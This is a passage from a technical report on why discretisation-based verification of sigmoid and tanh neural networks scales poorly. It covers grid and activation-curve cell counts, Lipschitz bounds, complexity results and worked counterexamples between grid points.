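# Discretisation-based verification of sigmoid and tanh networks: why it stops scaling and what its guarantees are worth

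## What is verified, what is discretised and what "larger" means

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that the trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region, not only on the inputs that were tested. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a program cannot check them one at a time. One way round this is discretisation, which replaces the region, or some curved part of the network's computation, with finitely many points or cells (small boxes that together cover the region) that a program can check one by one. The number of points or cells can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which is called state-space explosion. For this reason, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 works on verification, that discretisation does not scale to larger networks, and they single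 out networks that use the sigmoid and tanh functions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what is discretised and in which direction the network grows.

### Networks and the property to prove

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, with no loops. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the computation at layer i as

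zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here z₀ is the input, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ is a vector of offsets, both learned in training. The activation function σᵢ usually acts on each entry separately. Each entry of zᵢ corresponds to one neuron. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Without activation functions, the network would reduce to one matrix multiplication plus a constant, and verification would be easy.

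The activation functions at issue are

sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with values between 0 and 1

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)), with values between −1 and 1

Sigmoid and tanh have the same S shape, since tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1. Both always increase, steeply near zero and hardly at all far from it, and both are convex (curve upwards) to the left of zero and concave (curve downwards) to the right. Much of the verification literature deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which consists of two straight pieces. A verifier can treat a ReLU exactly by considering each piece in turn. No finite number of straight pieces reproduces a sigmoid exactly, so dividing one into pieces always involves some approximation, and someone has to choose how fine the pieces should be.

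A property to verify consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and it holds if the network's output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a network that steers an aircraft clear of intruders by always taking the action with the lowest score. One property requires the score of "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 whenever the aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, so that a distant intruder does not trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre.

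The most common property is local robustness, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks (2018)* also calls pointwise robustness. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Given an input x₀ that the network assigns to class c and a radius ε, local robustness means that every x within distance ε of x₀ also gets class c. X is then this neighbourhood of x₀, and Y is the set of score vectors in which c has the highest score. Authors often measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes X a box. For an image, this means that every pixel may change by up to ε at the same time. The margin at x is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class, and the property holds if the margin is positive throughout the box. An input in the box that gets a different class is a counterexample.

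A proof of local robustness covers only one neighbourhood of one input, and its value depends on the neighbourhood's size, ε. Meng and colleagues point out that a proof for a negligible ε shows little about the network's real robustness, while a very large ε may allow the image to change so much that it should be classified differently.

### Three answers, and two words with several meanings

A verifier returns "safe" if it proves that the property holds, a counterexample if it finds one, or "unknown" if its approximation is too coarse to settle the question.

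Suppose the network is a single sigmoid neuron, and the property is that inputs from 0 to 0.5 give outputs below 0.65. This is true, since sigmoid(0.5) is about 0.62. But if the verifier uses a single coarse box, in which inputs between 0 and 1 give outputs between 0.5 and 0.73, it cannot prove the property, because the box contains outputs above 0.65. It cannot produce a counterexample either, because none exists. If we cut the box in two at 0.5, the verifier can prove the property. In a real network, the next layer adds some neurons' outputs and subtracts others, so errors from many boxes accumulate and it is far less clear where to cut.

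*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two standard criteria for a verifier. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. The coarse verifier above is sound but not complete. A verifier that is complete but not sound is easy to build and nearly worthless as a guarantee. Szász and colleagues note that a heuristic search for counterexamples counts as complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search never wrongly rejects a robust network, but it may well approve a fragile one.

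In everything that follows, the two words have these meanings, with the proviso that a complete verifier may need a very long time. Readers who go to the literature should check each author's usage, because it varies:

- Liu and colleagues ask more of completeness. A complete solver must never return "unknown", and any violation it reports must be real.
- Meng and colleagues speak of alarms: a sound verifier misses no violation and a complete one raises no false alarm. If "unknown" counts as an alarm, this comes to the same thing as the definitions above.
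- Albarghouthi applies the words also to the logical formula that stands in for the network. A sound formula leaves out nothing the network can do, and a complete one adds nothing the network cannot do.

The terms "sound" and "complete" are most confusing when applied to DLV, a verification tool based on discretisation. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DLV, describes its analysis as sound, and as complete on the further assumption that its steps are "minimal", meaning so small that any change of class within a step shows up at one of its two ends. Liu and colleagues describe DLV as always complete, and sound only under that assumption. The two descriptions are consistent but use the terms differently. For a search for misclassifications, "sound" means that those it finds are genuine and "complete" that it misses none.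 For a verifier that certifies safety, the labels swap. This report uses the terms in the second sense, as Liu and colleagues do, so DLV's "safe" verdict is sound only if the steps are minimal.

Nearly every verifier proves properties of the network as a function on real numbers, but computers run the network with rounding. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number function and still be wrong about the deployed program, and they construct networks whose behaviour changes with machine details such as precision. Most of the literature on discretisation sets this problem aside.

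### What one can cut into pieces

Authors use "discretisation" for at least three different operations, and each has its own trouble with size.

The most direct way to discretise is to cut up the input region. One version runs the network on finitely many points in the region. Another divides the region into cells and bounds the network's output on each. MaxSens, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues review, lays a grid over the inputs, uses the largest rate at which the network can change in each cell to bound its output there, and takes the union of these bounds. Checking points leaves the space between them uncovered, and a sigmoid network's output can be unsafe between two points where it is safe. Cells cover the whole region, but their bounds may be too loose to prove the property, in which case the user must use smaller cells.

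If the network controls a machine, the verifier discretises the state of the whole system, such as the position and velocity of a vehicle. At each step, the network reads the state and chooses an action, and the state changes. The property to verify is that, from any starting state in a given set, the system does not enter a forbidden state at any step.

A verifier can also discretise the values inside the network. DLV, by Huang and colleagues, selects the neurons in a hidden layer whose values lie furthest from the layer's average, allows each to move up or down from its current value in a fixed number of equal steps, and searches the resulting grid for a change of class. Unlike a point on an input grid, a combination of hidden values that leads to the wrong class may not correspond to any input in the original region, so the verifier has to trace it back to one before calling it a counterexample.

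The last thing that can be discretised is the activation curve itself. Albarghouthi splits the sigmoid's input into four ranges at −1, 0 and 1, and records only the lowest and highest output for each: roughly 0 to 0.27, 0.27 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.73, and 0.73 to 1. The neuron becomes four if-then rules with no exponential, which an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic constraints can be satisfied) can handle. The encoding is sound because the true curve stays within these bounds, but incomplete because many other curves do too. The inputs stay continuous.

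Whether discretisation loses anything also depends on the data. An 8-bit greyscale pixel has one of 256 values, 0 to 255, and Huang and colleagues justify their approach on this ground. With ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel can move by at most 25 levels either way, so it has at most 51 possible values. A grid with one point per level is exact because it includes every 8-bit image in the region, though it may be too large to check in full.

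Speeds, angles and distances are different. A digital sensor delivers finitely many values, but often on so fine a scale that verifiers treat the readings as real numbers, and a practical grid then has gaps. Grids over hidden layers also have gaps, even in image networks. Finitely many images can produce only finitely many hidden values, but these are not evenly spaced, so an evenly spaced grid will in general miss them.

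### Where state-space explosion comes from

Model checking determines whether a finite model of a system meets its specification by exploring every state the model can reach. According to Clarke's *Model Checking*, he and his students Emerson and Sistla proposed it in the early 1980s for concurrent systems, in which several processes run side by side. Sifakis and Queille developed a similar technique in Grenoble at about the same time. Model checking becomes harder as processes are added, because their states multiply. Ten processes with four states each have 4¹⁰ joint states, a little over a million, and each further process multiplies the total by four.

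The analogy with networks is close. Input coordinates or neurons correspond to processes, and the pieces each is cut into correspond to a process's states. Clarke, in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*, calls state explosion the major disadvantage of model checking and says it is impossible to avoid in the worst case, but he adds that clever data structures and search algorithms have made it possible to verify systems with astronomical numbers of states. A program that visits the cases one at a time must do exponentially many checks, but one that can dismiss many cases together may do much better, at least on some systems.

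### Larger in which direction

"Larger" could refer to any of four quantities, and the forms of discretisation respond to them quite differently.

A grid over the inputs needs many more cells as the number of inputs grows. The aircraft network above has five numerical inputs plus a record of its previous action, while a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, the standard small test case in this field, has 784. Liu and colleagues report that the running time of MaxSens scales well with the number of layers and poorly with the input dimension. Extra layers increase the running time a little because each cell takes longer to process. The increase is larger if the added layers make the output change faster, because the cells must then be smaller to give useful bounds.

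A grid over hidden values has one dimension for each neuron in the layer, which can be far more than the input has. Huang and colleagues mention a small digit-recognition network with 21,632 neurons in its first layer. Moving the grid from the input of such a network to that layer would increase the number of dimensions from 784 to 21,632, unless the method varied only a selected few, as DLV does.

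When a method divides the activation curve into pieces, the difficulty of verification depends mainly on the total number of sigmoid or tanh neurons in all layers and hardly at all on input dimension. In the worst case, the solver has to consider every combination of pieces across those neurons. A network with two inputs and several hundred neurons is easy to verify with an input grid but may be infeasible with this method. The effective number of neurons may be smaller than the total, because if the input region is small, many neurons receive inputs that stay within a single piece and the solver has no choice to make for them.

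In a controlled system, the solver's problem also grows with the number of time steps. Reasoning about 20 steps takes the equivalent of 20 copies of the network chained together, so a controller of 300 neurons becomes a problem of 6,000. Albarghouthi describes the same unrolling for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. With a grid over the system's states, the verifier can reuse the same cells at every step, but its estimate of the reachable states gets looser as the steps add up, because the states reachable from one cell usually overlap several others. After enough steps, the verifier may no longer be able to exclude the forbidden states.

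The claim that discretisation fails on larger networks can therefore mean several things. Meng and colleagues do not specify which they intend, but they can hardly mean depth alone, because in the same passage they say that discretisation greatly simplifies the analysis of deep networks with comparatively few inputs.

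## How the number of cases grows

### Cells over the input region

Suppose a verifier tries to prove local robustness by cutting the input box into cells and running the network once per cell, at the centre. Each run covers its whole cell only if there is a limit on how fast the margin can fall between the centre and the edge. A Lipschitz constant L is such a limit: if no input coordinate changes by more than r, the margin changes by at most L·r. In a cell with centre c and half-width r, every input x therefore satisfies

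margin(x) ≥ margin(c) − L·r

Let μ be the smallest margin anywhere in the box. The margin at every centre is then at least μ, so cells with a half-width just under μ/L are small enough for the proof to go through. (This takes L as given, and finding a valid L is a problem of its own.) The box has half-width ε, so about εL/μ cells fit along each coordinate, and with d coordinates the grid has about

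(εL/μ)ᵈ

cells. Take ε = 0.1, L = 10 and μ = 0.1, which puts ten cells along each coordinate. Two inputs need 100 cells, five need 100,000, and a 28-by-28 image needs 10⁷⁸⁴. At a million checks a second, five inputs take a tenth of a second, ten take just under three hours and fifteen take about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster would buy three more inputs.

The ratio εL/μ matters as much as the exponent. If it is below 1, one run at the centre of the box proves the property, however many inputs there are. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, any margin above 1 at the centre is enough. But a ratio of 2 gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells for the image, or about 10²³⁶, so at that size verification with a uniform grid is almost always either trivial or infeasible.

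Keeping L at 10 for an image is also optimistic. For a linear function, L is the sum of the absolute weights, because every coordinate can change at once within the box. Five inputs with weights of 0.1 give L = 0.5, and 784 such inputs give L = 78.4. In a nonlinear network, small sensitivities to many pixels add up in the same way. If each added layer doubled L, ten more layers would multiply the cell count for five inputs by 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

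A verifier can start with large cells and split only those it cannot settle, which takes much less work than a uniform grid if small margins occur in only a small part of the box. But splitting a cell once along every coordinate still produces 2ᵈ smaller cells, which is 32 for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the image.

For 8-bit images, the verifier can check every image in the box without using L or μ. If each of the 784 pixels may move by at most one grey level, it has three possible values, and there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10³⁷⁴. With ε = 0.1 and 51 values per pixel, there are about 10¹³³⁹. At a million images a second, checking every combination of three values per pixel would take about nine months for a single row of 28 pixels. Huang and colleagues concede that exploring a region exhaustively in unit steps is impractical, which is one reason DLV is more selective.

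Discretising a couple of inputs can still help. The aircraft system has seven inputs, and its designers replaced two of them, the previous action and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, each with a finite set of values. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this gave 45 combinations, each with its own five-input network. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the designers did this because of hardware limits and that it also made each network easier to verify.

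### Pieces of the activation curve

If a verifier cuts the activation curve instead, with K pieces for each of N neurons, there are up to

Kᴺ

combinations of pieces. Albarghouthi's encoding of the sigmoid has K = 4, which gives about 10¹² combinations for 20 neurons and about 10¹⁸¹ for 300. For ReLU the count is 2ᴺ, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues report that the naive approach, in which an SMT solver enumerates these cases, does blow up in practice and works only for very small networks.

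How large K must be depends on the accuracy needed. Suppose that a straight line joins two points on the curve whose inputs are h apart. By the standard error formula for linear interpolation, the line is never further from the curve than h²/8 times the largest second derivative (in absolute value) between the two points. For the sigmoid, the second derivative is s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), where s = sigmoid(x), and it never exceeds 1/(6√3), about 0.096. For tanh, the limit is 4/(3√3), about 0.770. Hence

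error ≤ 0.012h² for sigmoid

error ≤ 0.096h² for tanh

The tanh error is eight times the sigmoid error because tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1. The factor of 2 inside the sigmoid multiplies the second derivative by 4, and the factor outside doubles it.

To keep the sigmoid's approximation error below 0.001, each piece can be at most 0.288 long, so the interval from −8 to 8 needs 56 equal pieces. Tanh needs 157 on the same interval. Beyond ±8 the sigmoid is within 0.0004 of 0 or 1, so one flat piece on each side is enough. With 56 pieces for each of 20 neurons, there are about 10³⁵ combinations. Using longer pieces where the curve is nearly straight roughly halves the number per neuron, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

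K also depends on the size of the network. If a neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of 1, each off by up to 0.001, its total can be off by 0.1. To keep the total within 0.001, each of the 100 curves needs an error of at most 0.00001, which takes 555 equal pieces per curve instead of 56. The number of pieces grows only with the square root of the accuracy, so this increases the number of cases much less than the exponent N does.

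Because the pieces only approximate the curve, a solver can check every combination and still return "unknown". The user then has to divide the curve into smaller pieces and start again.

### A limit on methods that only run the network

In the worst case, a method that learns about the network only by running it cannot do better than the input grid by choosing its test points more cleverly. The argument goes back to Nemirovski and Yudin's work on the complexity of optimisation, and Nesterov gives a textbook version.

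Suppose the method knows L, may choose each input in the light of earlier results, and has so far seen a margin of exactly μ every time. Divide the box into cells of half-width r, slightly more than μ/L. If there are more cells than runs, at least one cell has no tested input in its interior. Let c be its centre, write ‖x − c‖ for the largest difference in any coordinate, and consider the function

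m(x) = μ − L·max(0, r − ‖x − c‖)

Outside the cell, m equals μ. At c it drops to μ − L·r, which is below zero, and its rate of change never exceeds L. Every run so far is consistent with m, which violates the property, and also with a margin of μ everywhere, which satisfies it. A method that answers "safe" at this point is therefore wrong if the true margin is m.

Any sound method of this kind therefore needs about as many runs as there are cells, roughly (εL/μ)ᵈ, so the grid is close to optimal. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) gives the general result that finding the minimum of an L-Lipschitz function on a unit cube to within an accuracy a takes on the order of (L/a)ᵈ evaluations, which a uniform grid achieves. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) describes the adversary behind this bound as a "resisting oracle" that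 puts the minimum in the last cell the method checks.

Choosing points at random changes little. With 100,000 cells and 50,000 random runs, some cell has at most a 50% chance of containing a tested point, and the dip could be in that cell. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) uses a similar argument in a proof, placing the optimum in a cube that the method has probably not visited.

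Some verification methods work this way. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes one that searches for the network's lowest and highest outputs using an estimated Lipschitz constant. It treats a problem with d inputs as a nest of one-dimensional searches, so each step of an outer search requires a complete inner search. If every search takes q steps, the total is qᵈ runs of the network. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) also use nested optimisation in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, and report that it is efficient and scalable. This is compatible with the lower bound if "scalable" refers to the size of the network, since a larger network only makes each run slower, but the method cannot in general scale with the number of inputs that vary.

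The lower bound does not apply to a verifier that uses the network's weights. The argument relies on choosing the function after seeing the test points, but the weights already determine the function. For example, a single sigmoid neuron with 784 inputs has its lowest output over the box at the corner where each input with a positive weight takes its lowest value and each input with a negative weight takes its highest. A verifier that knows the weights can therefore find the lowest output with one evaluation, while a grid might need 10⁷⁸⁴.

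Even the hidden dip is easy to find by reading the network's parameters. A ReLU network with a few thousand neurons can compute m exactly for 784 inputs. Its first layer computes x − c and c − x, so the coordinates of c appear among that layer's offsets.

### Worst cases for methods that read the weights

Other networks hide their violations much better. Katz and colleagues show this for ReLU networks by translating a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into verification. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

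y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of the outputs for all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula is true. A counterexample to the property "the sum stays below the number of clauses" is therefore a solution of the formula.

The network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues add a small component meant to exclude every value except 0 and 1. As printed, the component does not do this, because its output at x = 0.5 is 0, which their constraint allows. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0 fixes the problem, because this expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

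Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is thus NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but an algorithm that always found one in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) states that the complementary problem, proving that there is no counterexample, is coNP-complete. A "safe" verdict requires such a proof.

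The translation uses one input for each variable, so its hard cases have many inputs. What happens if the number of inputs stays fixed and only the network grows? Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, answer this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron switches between its two pieces along a flat boundary in the input space: a line for two inputs, a plane for three. Between these boundaries, the network is linear, and a verifier can settle each region by linear programming, for which polynomial-time algorithms exist. The crucial fact is how few regions there are. N boundaries cut a d-dimensional space into at most

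C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N. For 300 neurons this is 45,151 regions with two inputs and about 2 × 10¹⁰ with five, against the 10⁹⁰ combinations of pieces. Most of the combinations correspond to no input at all.

The main factor in Ferlez and Shoukry's running time grows as Nᵈ⁺² for N neurons and d inputs, and is multiplied by the time needed to solve each linear program. Doubling the neurons multiplies that factor by 16 for two inputs and by 128 for five. For 784 inputs the exponent is 786, so the result does not help with images. Ferlez and Shoukry note that their result is consistent with the 3-SAT proof because the exponent grows with the number of inputs.

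The same counting works for a sigmoid layer cut into pieces. A neuron with K pieces has K − 1 parallel boundaries, so 300 neurons with four pieces each have 900. With two inputs, these boundaries make at most 405,451 regions, far fewer than the 4³⁰⁰ possible combinations of pieces. With 56 pieces per neuron, there are 16,500 boundaries and at most about 136 million regions. Solving that many linear programs is feasible, which suggests that Kᴺ greatly overstates the difficulty for wide, shallow networks with few inputs.

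Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for a second architecture, the two-level lattice network, which takes minima and then maxima of linear functions. This may not carry over to deep networks. They point out that the number of linear pieces in some deep networks grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and rewriting such a network as a lattice would make it exponentially larger.

Verification can be hard even for narrow networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) studies how few neurons per layer a deep ReLU network can have and still be intractable to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also covers curved activations. It distinguishes exact verification from a "robust" variant, which it lists as NP-complete at a width of six for activations including sigmoid and tanh. The output of such a network depends on only six weighted sums of the inputs, so the hardness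 cannot come from a large input dimension.

This is consistent with the grid count, which for six dimensions is only (εL/μ)⁶, because the Lipschitz constant L can double with every layer and the margin μ can shrink just as fast. With 50 layers, εL/μ may be extremely large. The grid for a deep network stays manageable only if L and μ keep reasonable values.

It is not known whether any algorithm can always give an answer for exact sigmoid and tanh networks. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) connect this question to one that Tarski posed in the 1950s, which is whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Such an algorithm could also verify sigmoid and tanh networks, because both functions are simple expressions in the exponential.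 Isac and colleagues also prove the converse, but only for networks that may also use a less common activation, ln(max(0, x) + 1), so they have not shown that the two problems are equally hard for sigmoid and tanh alone.

Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, if the output may be off by a stated tolerance, finding the range of a network's outputs is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous activation, including sigmoid. This is probably the best theoretical argument for cutting the curve into pieces, because doing so replaces a problem that may have no algorithm with one that certainly has one. The new problem still takes exponential time in the worst case, and the verdict is "unknown" when the margin is smaller than the tolerance.

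### What is left after pruning

A solver may have to examine fewer combinations for a particular trained network than these worst cases suggest. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) notes that computing the exact output set of a ReLU network can take 2ᴺ linear problems, so current tools use branch and bound. They bound the output over a region and split the region only where the bound is too loose to decide.

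Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, can avoid many case splits. It treats a ReLU neuron as a single constraint and tries to satisfy it by adjusting values, and it considers the two linear pieces separately only after five failed attempts. It also tightens the limits on each neuron's input. If the lower limit rises above zero or the upper limit falls below it, only one piece is possible and no split is needed. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier choice responsible and abandons everything that followed from that choice.

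On the aircraft networks, with 300 ReLU neurons each, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons fixed the states of the rest. The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 to 69. For the property that limits the score of "do nothing" when the intruder is far away, the average was 47. A complete tree of that depth would have 2⁴⁷ branches, about 10¹⁴, but the solver needed only about 37,000 splits per network on the 41 networks where it finished. It ran out of time on the other four. A property about an intruder directly ahead took 570 splits per network. The solver therefore avoided nearly all of the 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the number it had to examine varied widely between properties.

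There is less reason to expect such savings with S-shaped activations cut into many pieces. If the inputs to a sigmoid neuron range over an interval of length 1, that interval touches at most two pieces when the cuts are at −1, 0 and 1, but it can touch five when there are 56 equal pieces between −8 and 8. The finer cut makes the approximation accurate enough to be useful, but it also leaves more neurons undecided, with more choices for each. Merging neurons can also reduce the number of cases. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* describes methods that do this with a proven limit on the error, some of which also handle tanh.

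*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) claims that adding a little random noise to the weights of hard networks does not make them easy to verify. The simplex method for linear programming, by contrast, takes exponential time on some carefully built problems but polynomial time on average after small random changes to them. The paper's result rules out one explanation for the success of pruning, that hard networks are so contrived that a little noise would make them easy. It leaves open whether training tends to produce easy networks, since a trained network is not a hard one with noise added.

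*DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) counts the linear regions of small trained ReLU networks. Most of the networks had one or two orders of magnitude fewer regions than a known theoretical estimate, which is itself below 2ᴺ. Growth still seemed exponential in the number of neurons, and the paper concludes that the problem remains hard. The main experiments do not quite support that reading, because neurons and inputs increased together. The networks learned to multiply several numbers, and the width of each layer was proportional to how many numbers there were. Exponential growth would be expected in that setting even if verification time were only polynomial in the neurons for a fixed number of inputs, as Ferlez and Shoukry prove for one hidden layer.

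Girard-Satabin and colleagues also drew 10,000 random inputs for selected networks and recorded which region each fell into. In some networks, a very small number of regions held almost 70% of the inputs. The researchers suggest that checking these regions first could give a useful partial guarantee with a fraction of the computation, but it would not rule out a counterexample in one of the many small regions remaining.

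## What finitely many checks prove about a non-convex network

Running a network at a million points proves the property only at those points. The cell counts above assumed a Lipschitz constant, which lets each run also bound the network's output at nearby points. For a few kinds of function, the best known being convex functions, finitely many runs are enough, even without such a constant, to decide whether the property holds throughout a region.

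### When checking the corners is enough

Write the property as a violation function v, which is positive exactly where the property fails. If an output must not exceed 0.5, v is the output minus 0.5. The function is convex if, for any two inputs x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

v(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λv(x) + (1 − λ)v(y)

Every point in a box is a weighted average of the box's corners. If v is convex, applying the convexity inequality repeatedly shows that its value at a point is at most the same weighted average of its values at the corners, and therefore at most the largest of them. So if no corner violates the property, no point in the box does, and finitely many runs are enough for a sound proof.

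Checking every corner still takes 2ᵈ runs for d inputs, which is about a million for 20 inputs and infeasible for an image. Skipping corners is risky because a convex function can be zero at every corner but one. For example, on the box where every input lies between 0 and 1, the single ReLU neuron max(0, x₁ + … + x_d − d + 0.5) is positive only near the corner where all inputs are 1.

Some networks need far fewer runs because each input can push the output in only one direction, as with the single sigmoid neuron discussed earlier. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two sigmoid neurons, all-positive weights and two inputs, one between 2 and 3 and the other between 1 and 2. Raising either input raises both neurons and therefore the output, so the output is lowest at (2, 1) and highest at (3, 2). Running the network at those two points shows that the output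 stays between about 5.69 and 6.49. Trained networks usually mix positive and negative weights, so raising one input pushes some neurons up and others down, with no fixed net effect on the output.

### Non-convex neurons and non-convex networks

"Non-convex" can describe a single neuron's activation function or the function that the whole network computes, and the two do not always go together.

Sigmoid and tanh are non-convex as activation functions because of their S shape, while ReLU is convex. But a ReLU network is usually non-convex too, because it multiplies some neurons' outputs by negative weights, and this turns a convex function into a concave one. Consider the three-neuron network

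t(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. Checking only x = 0 and x = 2 would suggest that the output never exceeds 0 between them.

If all weights after the first layer were non-negative, a ReLU network's outputs would be convex functions of its inputs. Even then, the violation function for local robustness would not in general be convex, because it is the difference between two scores, and subtracting a convex score adds a concave term.

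ReLU's advantage is that it is piecewise linear. The function t is linear between its kinks at 0, 1 and 2, so its maximum on the interval must be at one of these three points, and three runs prove that it is 1. With more inputs, the same reasoning applies to each linear region, and linear programming can find the corner where the function is largest without checking every corner.

Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, describe an exact method of this type. It pushes the set of possible inputs through the network one neuron at a time. If a ReLU's input can be either negative or non-negative, the method splits the set into those two cases and applies the matching linear rule to each; otherwise it keeps the set whole. The resulting list of output sets is exact, but its length can grow exponentially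 with the number of neurons.

Antal and colleagues extend the method to any activation function made of straight pieces, including "hard" versions of sigmoid and tanh, which are flat, then sloping, then flat again. The method handles these functions exactly even though they are S-shaped and non-convex. The difficulty with the ordinary sigmoid and tanh is therefore their curvature, because of which no finite list of points or linear regions is sure to include the worst case.

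### A violation between the grid points

A sigmoid network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how a grid check can go wrong. Let σ stand for the sigmoid and take

b(x) = σ(100(x − 0.27)) − σ(100(x − 0.33))

The first neuron switches on near x = 0.27 and the second cancels it near x = 0.33, leaving a narrow bump between them. The property to verify is that b(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1.

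Suppose the verifier checks six points, 0.2 apart. Among these points, b is largest at 0.2 and 0.4, where it is about 0.0009, so every check passes by a wide margin. But b(0.3) = σ(3) − σ(−3), which is about 0.905, so the property is false. The output exceeds 0.5 from about 0.270 to 0.330, which is 6% of the input range.

The problem does not show in the sampled values. A margin of 0.499 at every point is little more reassuring than a margin of 0.1 unless one knows how fast the function can change.

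For b, a limit on the rate of change is easy to derive. The sigmoid's slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is never more than 1/4, and the factor of 100 raises the limit for each neuron to 25. Since both slopes are positive and b subtracts one neuron from the other, b's own slope lies between −25 and 25. Each of the six points can stand for a cell reaching 0.1 to either side, and together these cells cover the whole range. Within a cell,

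b(x) ≤ b(centre) + 25 × 0.1 ≤ 0.001 + 2.5

The upper limit of about 2.5 is far above 0.5, so the verifier must answer "unknown" instead of "safe". That result is a reason to refine the grid. Halving the spacing puts a point at 0.3, which is a counterexample.

The early success depends on the bump's location. If its centre had been at 0.35, the grid with a spacing of 0.1 would have missed it too, with values of about 0.12 at 0.3 and 0.4. The verifier would again have returned "unknown", because 0.12 + 25 × 0.05 is more than 0.5, and it would have found the violation after the next halving. A verifier without the Lipschitz bound would have returned "safe" both times.

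An estimated Lipschitz constant does not give the same protection, because it is computed from the same samples that missed the bump. The steepest change between neighbouring points on the six-point grid is about 0.0009 over a distance of 0.2, which suggests a constant of 0.0045. With that value, the verifier would calculate an upper bound on b of about 0.0014 and report a false property as proved.

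### What restores soundness, and what it costs

A discretised check is sound if the cells cover the whole region and the verifier has, for each cell, a bound that holds at every point in it. DLV replaces this bound with the assumption that its steps are minimal, and no bound is needed if the inputs can take only the values checked. Verifiers obtain bounds in three main ways, which differ mostly in how loose they are. The difference is easiest to see with a property that holds, such as b(x) ≤ 0.95 on the same interval. The highest value of b there is 0.905, which leaves a margin of only 0.045.

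A Lipschitz constant is the simplest tool. With a constant of 25, the proof is sure to succeed wherever a cell lies only if the cell's half-width is at most 0.045/25, or about 0.0018. Covering the interval then takes 279 equal cells. If the verifier starts with the whole interval and halves only the cells it cannot settle, it needs 26 cells and 51 runs, because large cells are enough where b is close to zero.

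A valid but loose constant takes little computation to find. The standard method calculates a limit for each layer, equal to the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron times the greatest slope of the activation, and multiplies these limits together. For b this gives 25 for the hidden layer and 2 for the output layer, so the constant is 50. This is twice the limit derived above because the method ignores that the two neurons push the output in opposite directions. Doubling the constant doubles the number of equal cells when the network has one input and multiplies it by 1,024 when it has ten. In a deep network the looseness can compound from layer to layer.

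Interval bounds are the boxes from the earlier single-neuron example, one for each neuron. On the cell from 0.4 to 1, the first neuron is at most 1 and the second is at least 0.9991, so b is at most 0.0009 over the cell. With the constant 25, proving even b ≤ 0.5 there requires splitting the cell into 16 equal parts. Interval bounds are much tighter here because they account for both neurons being on the flat part of the curve.

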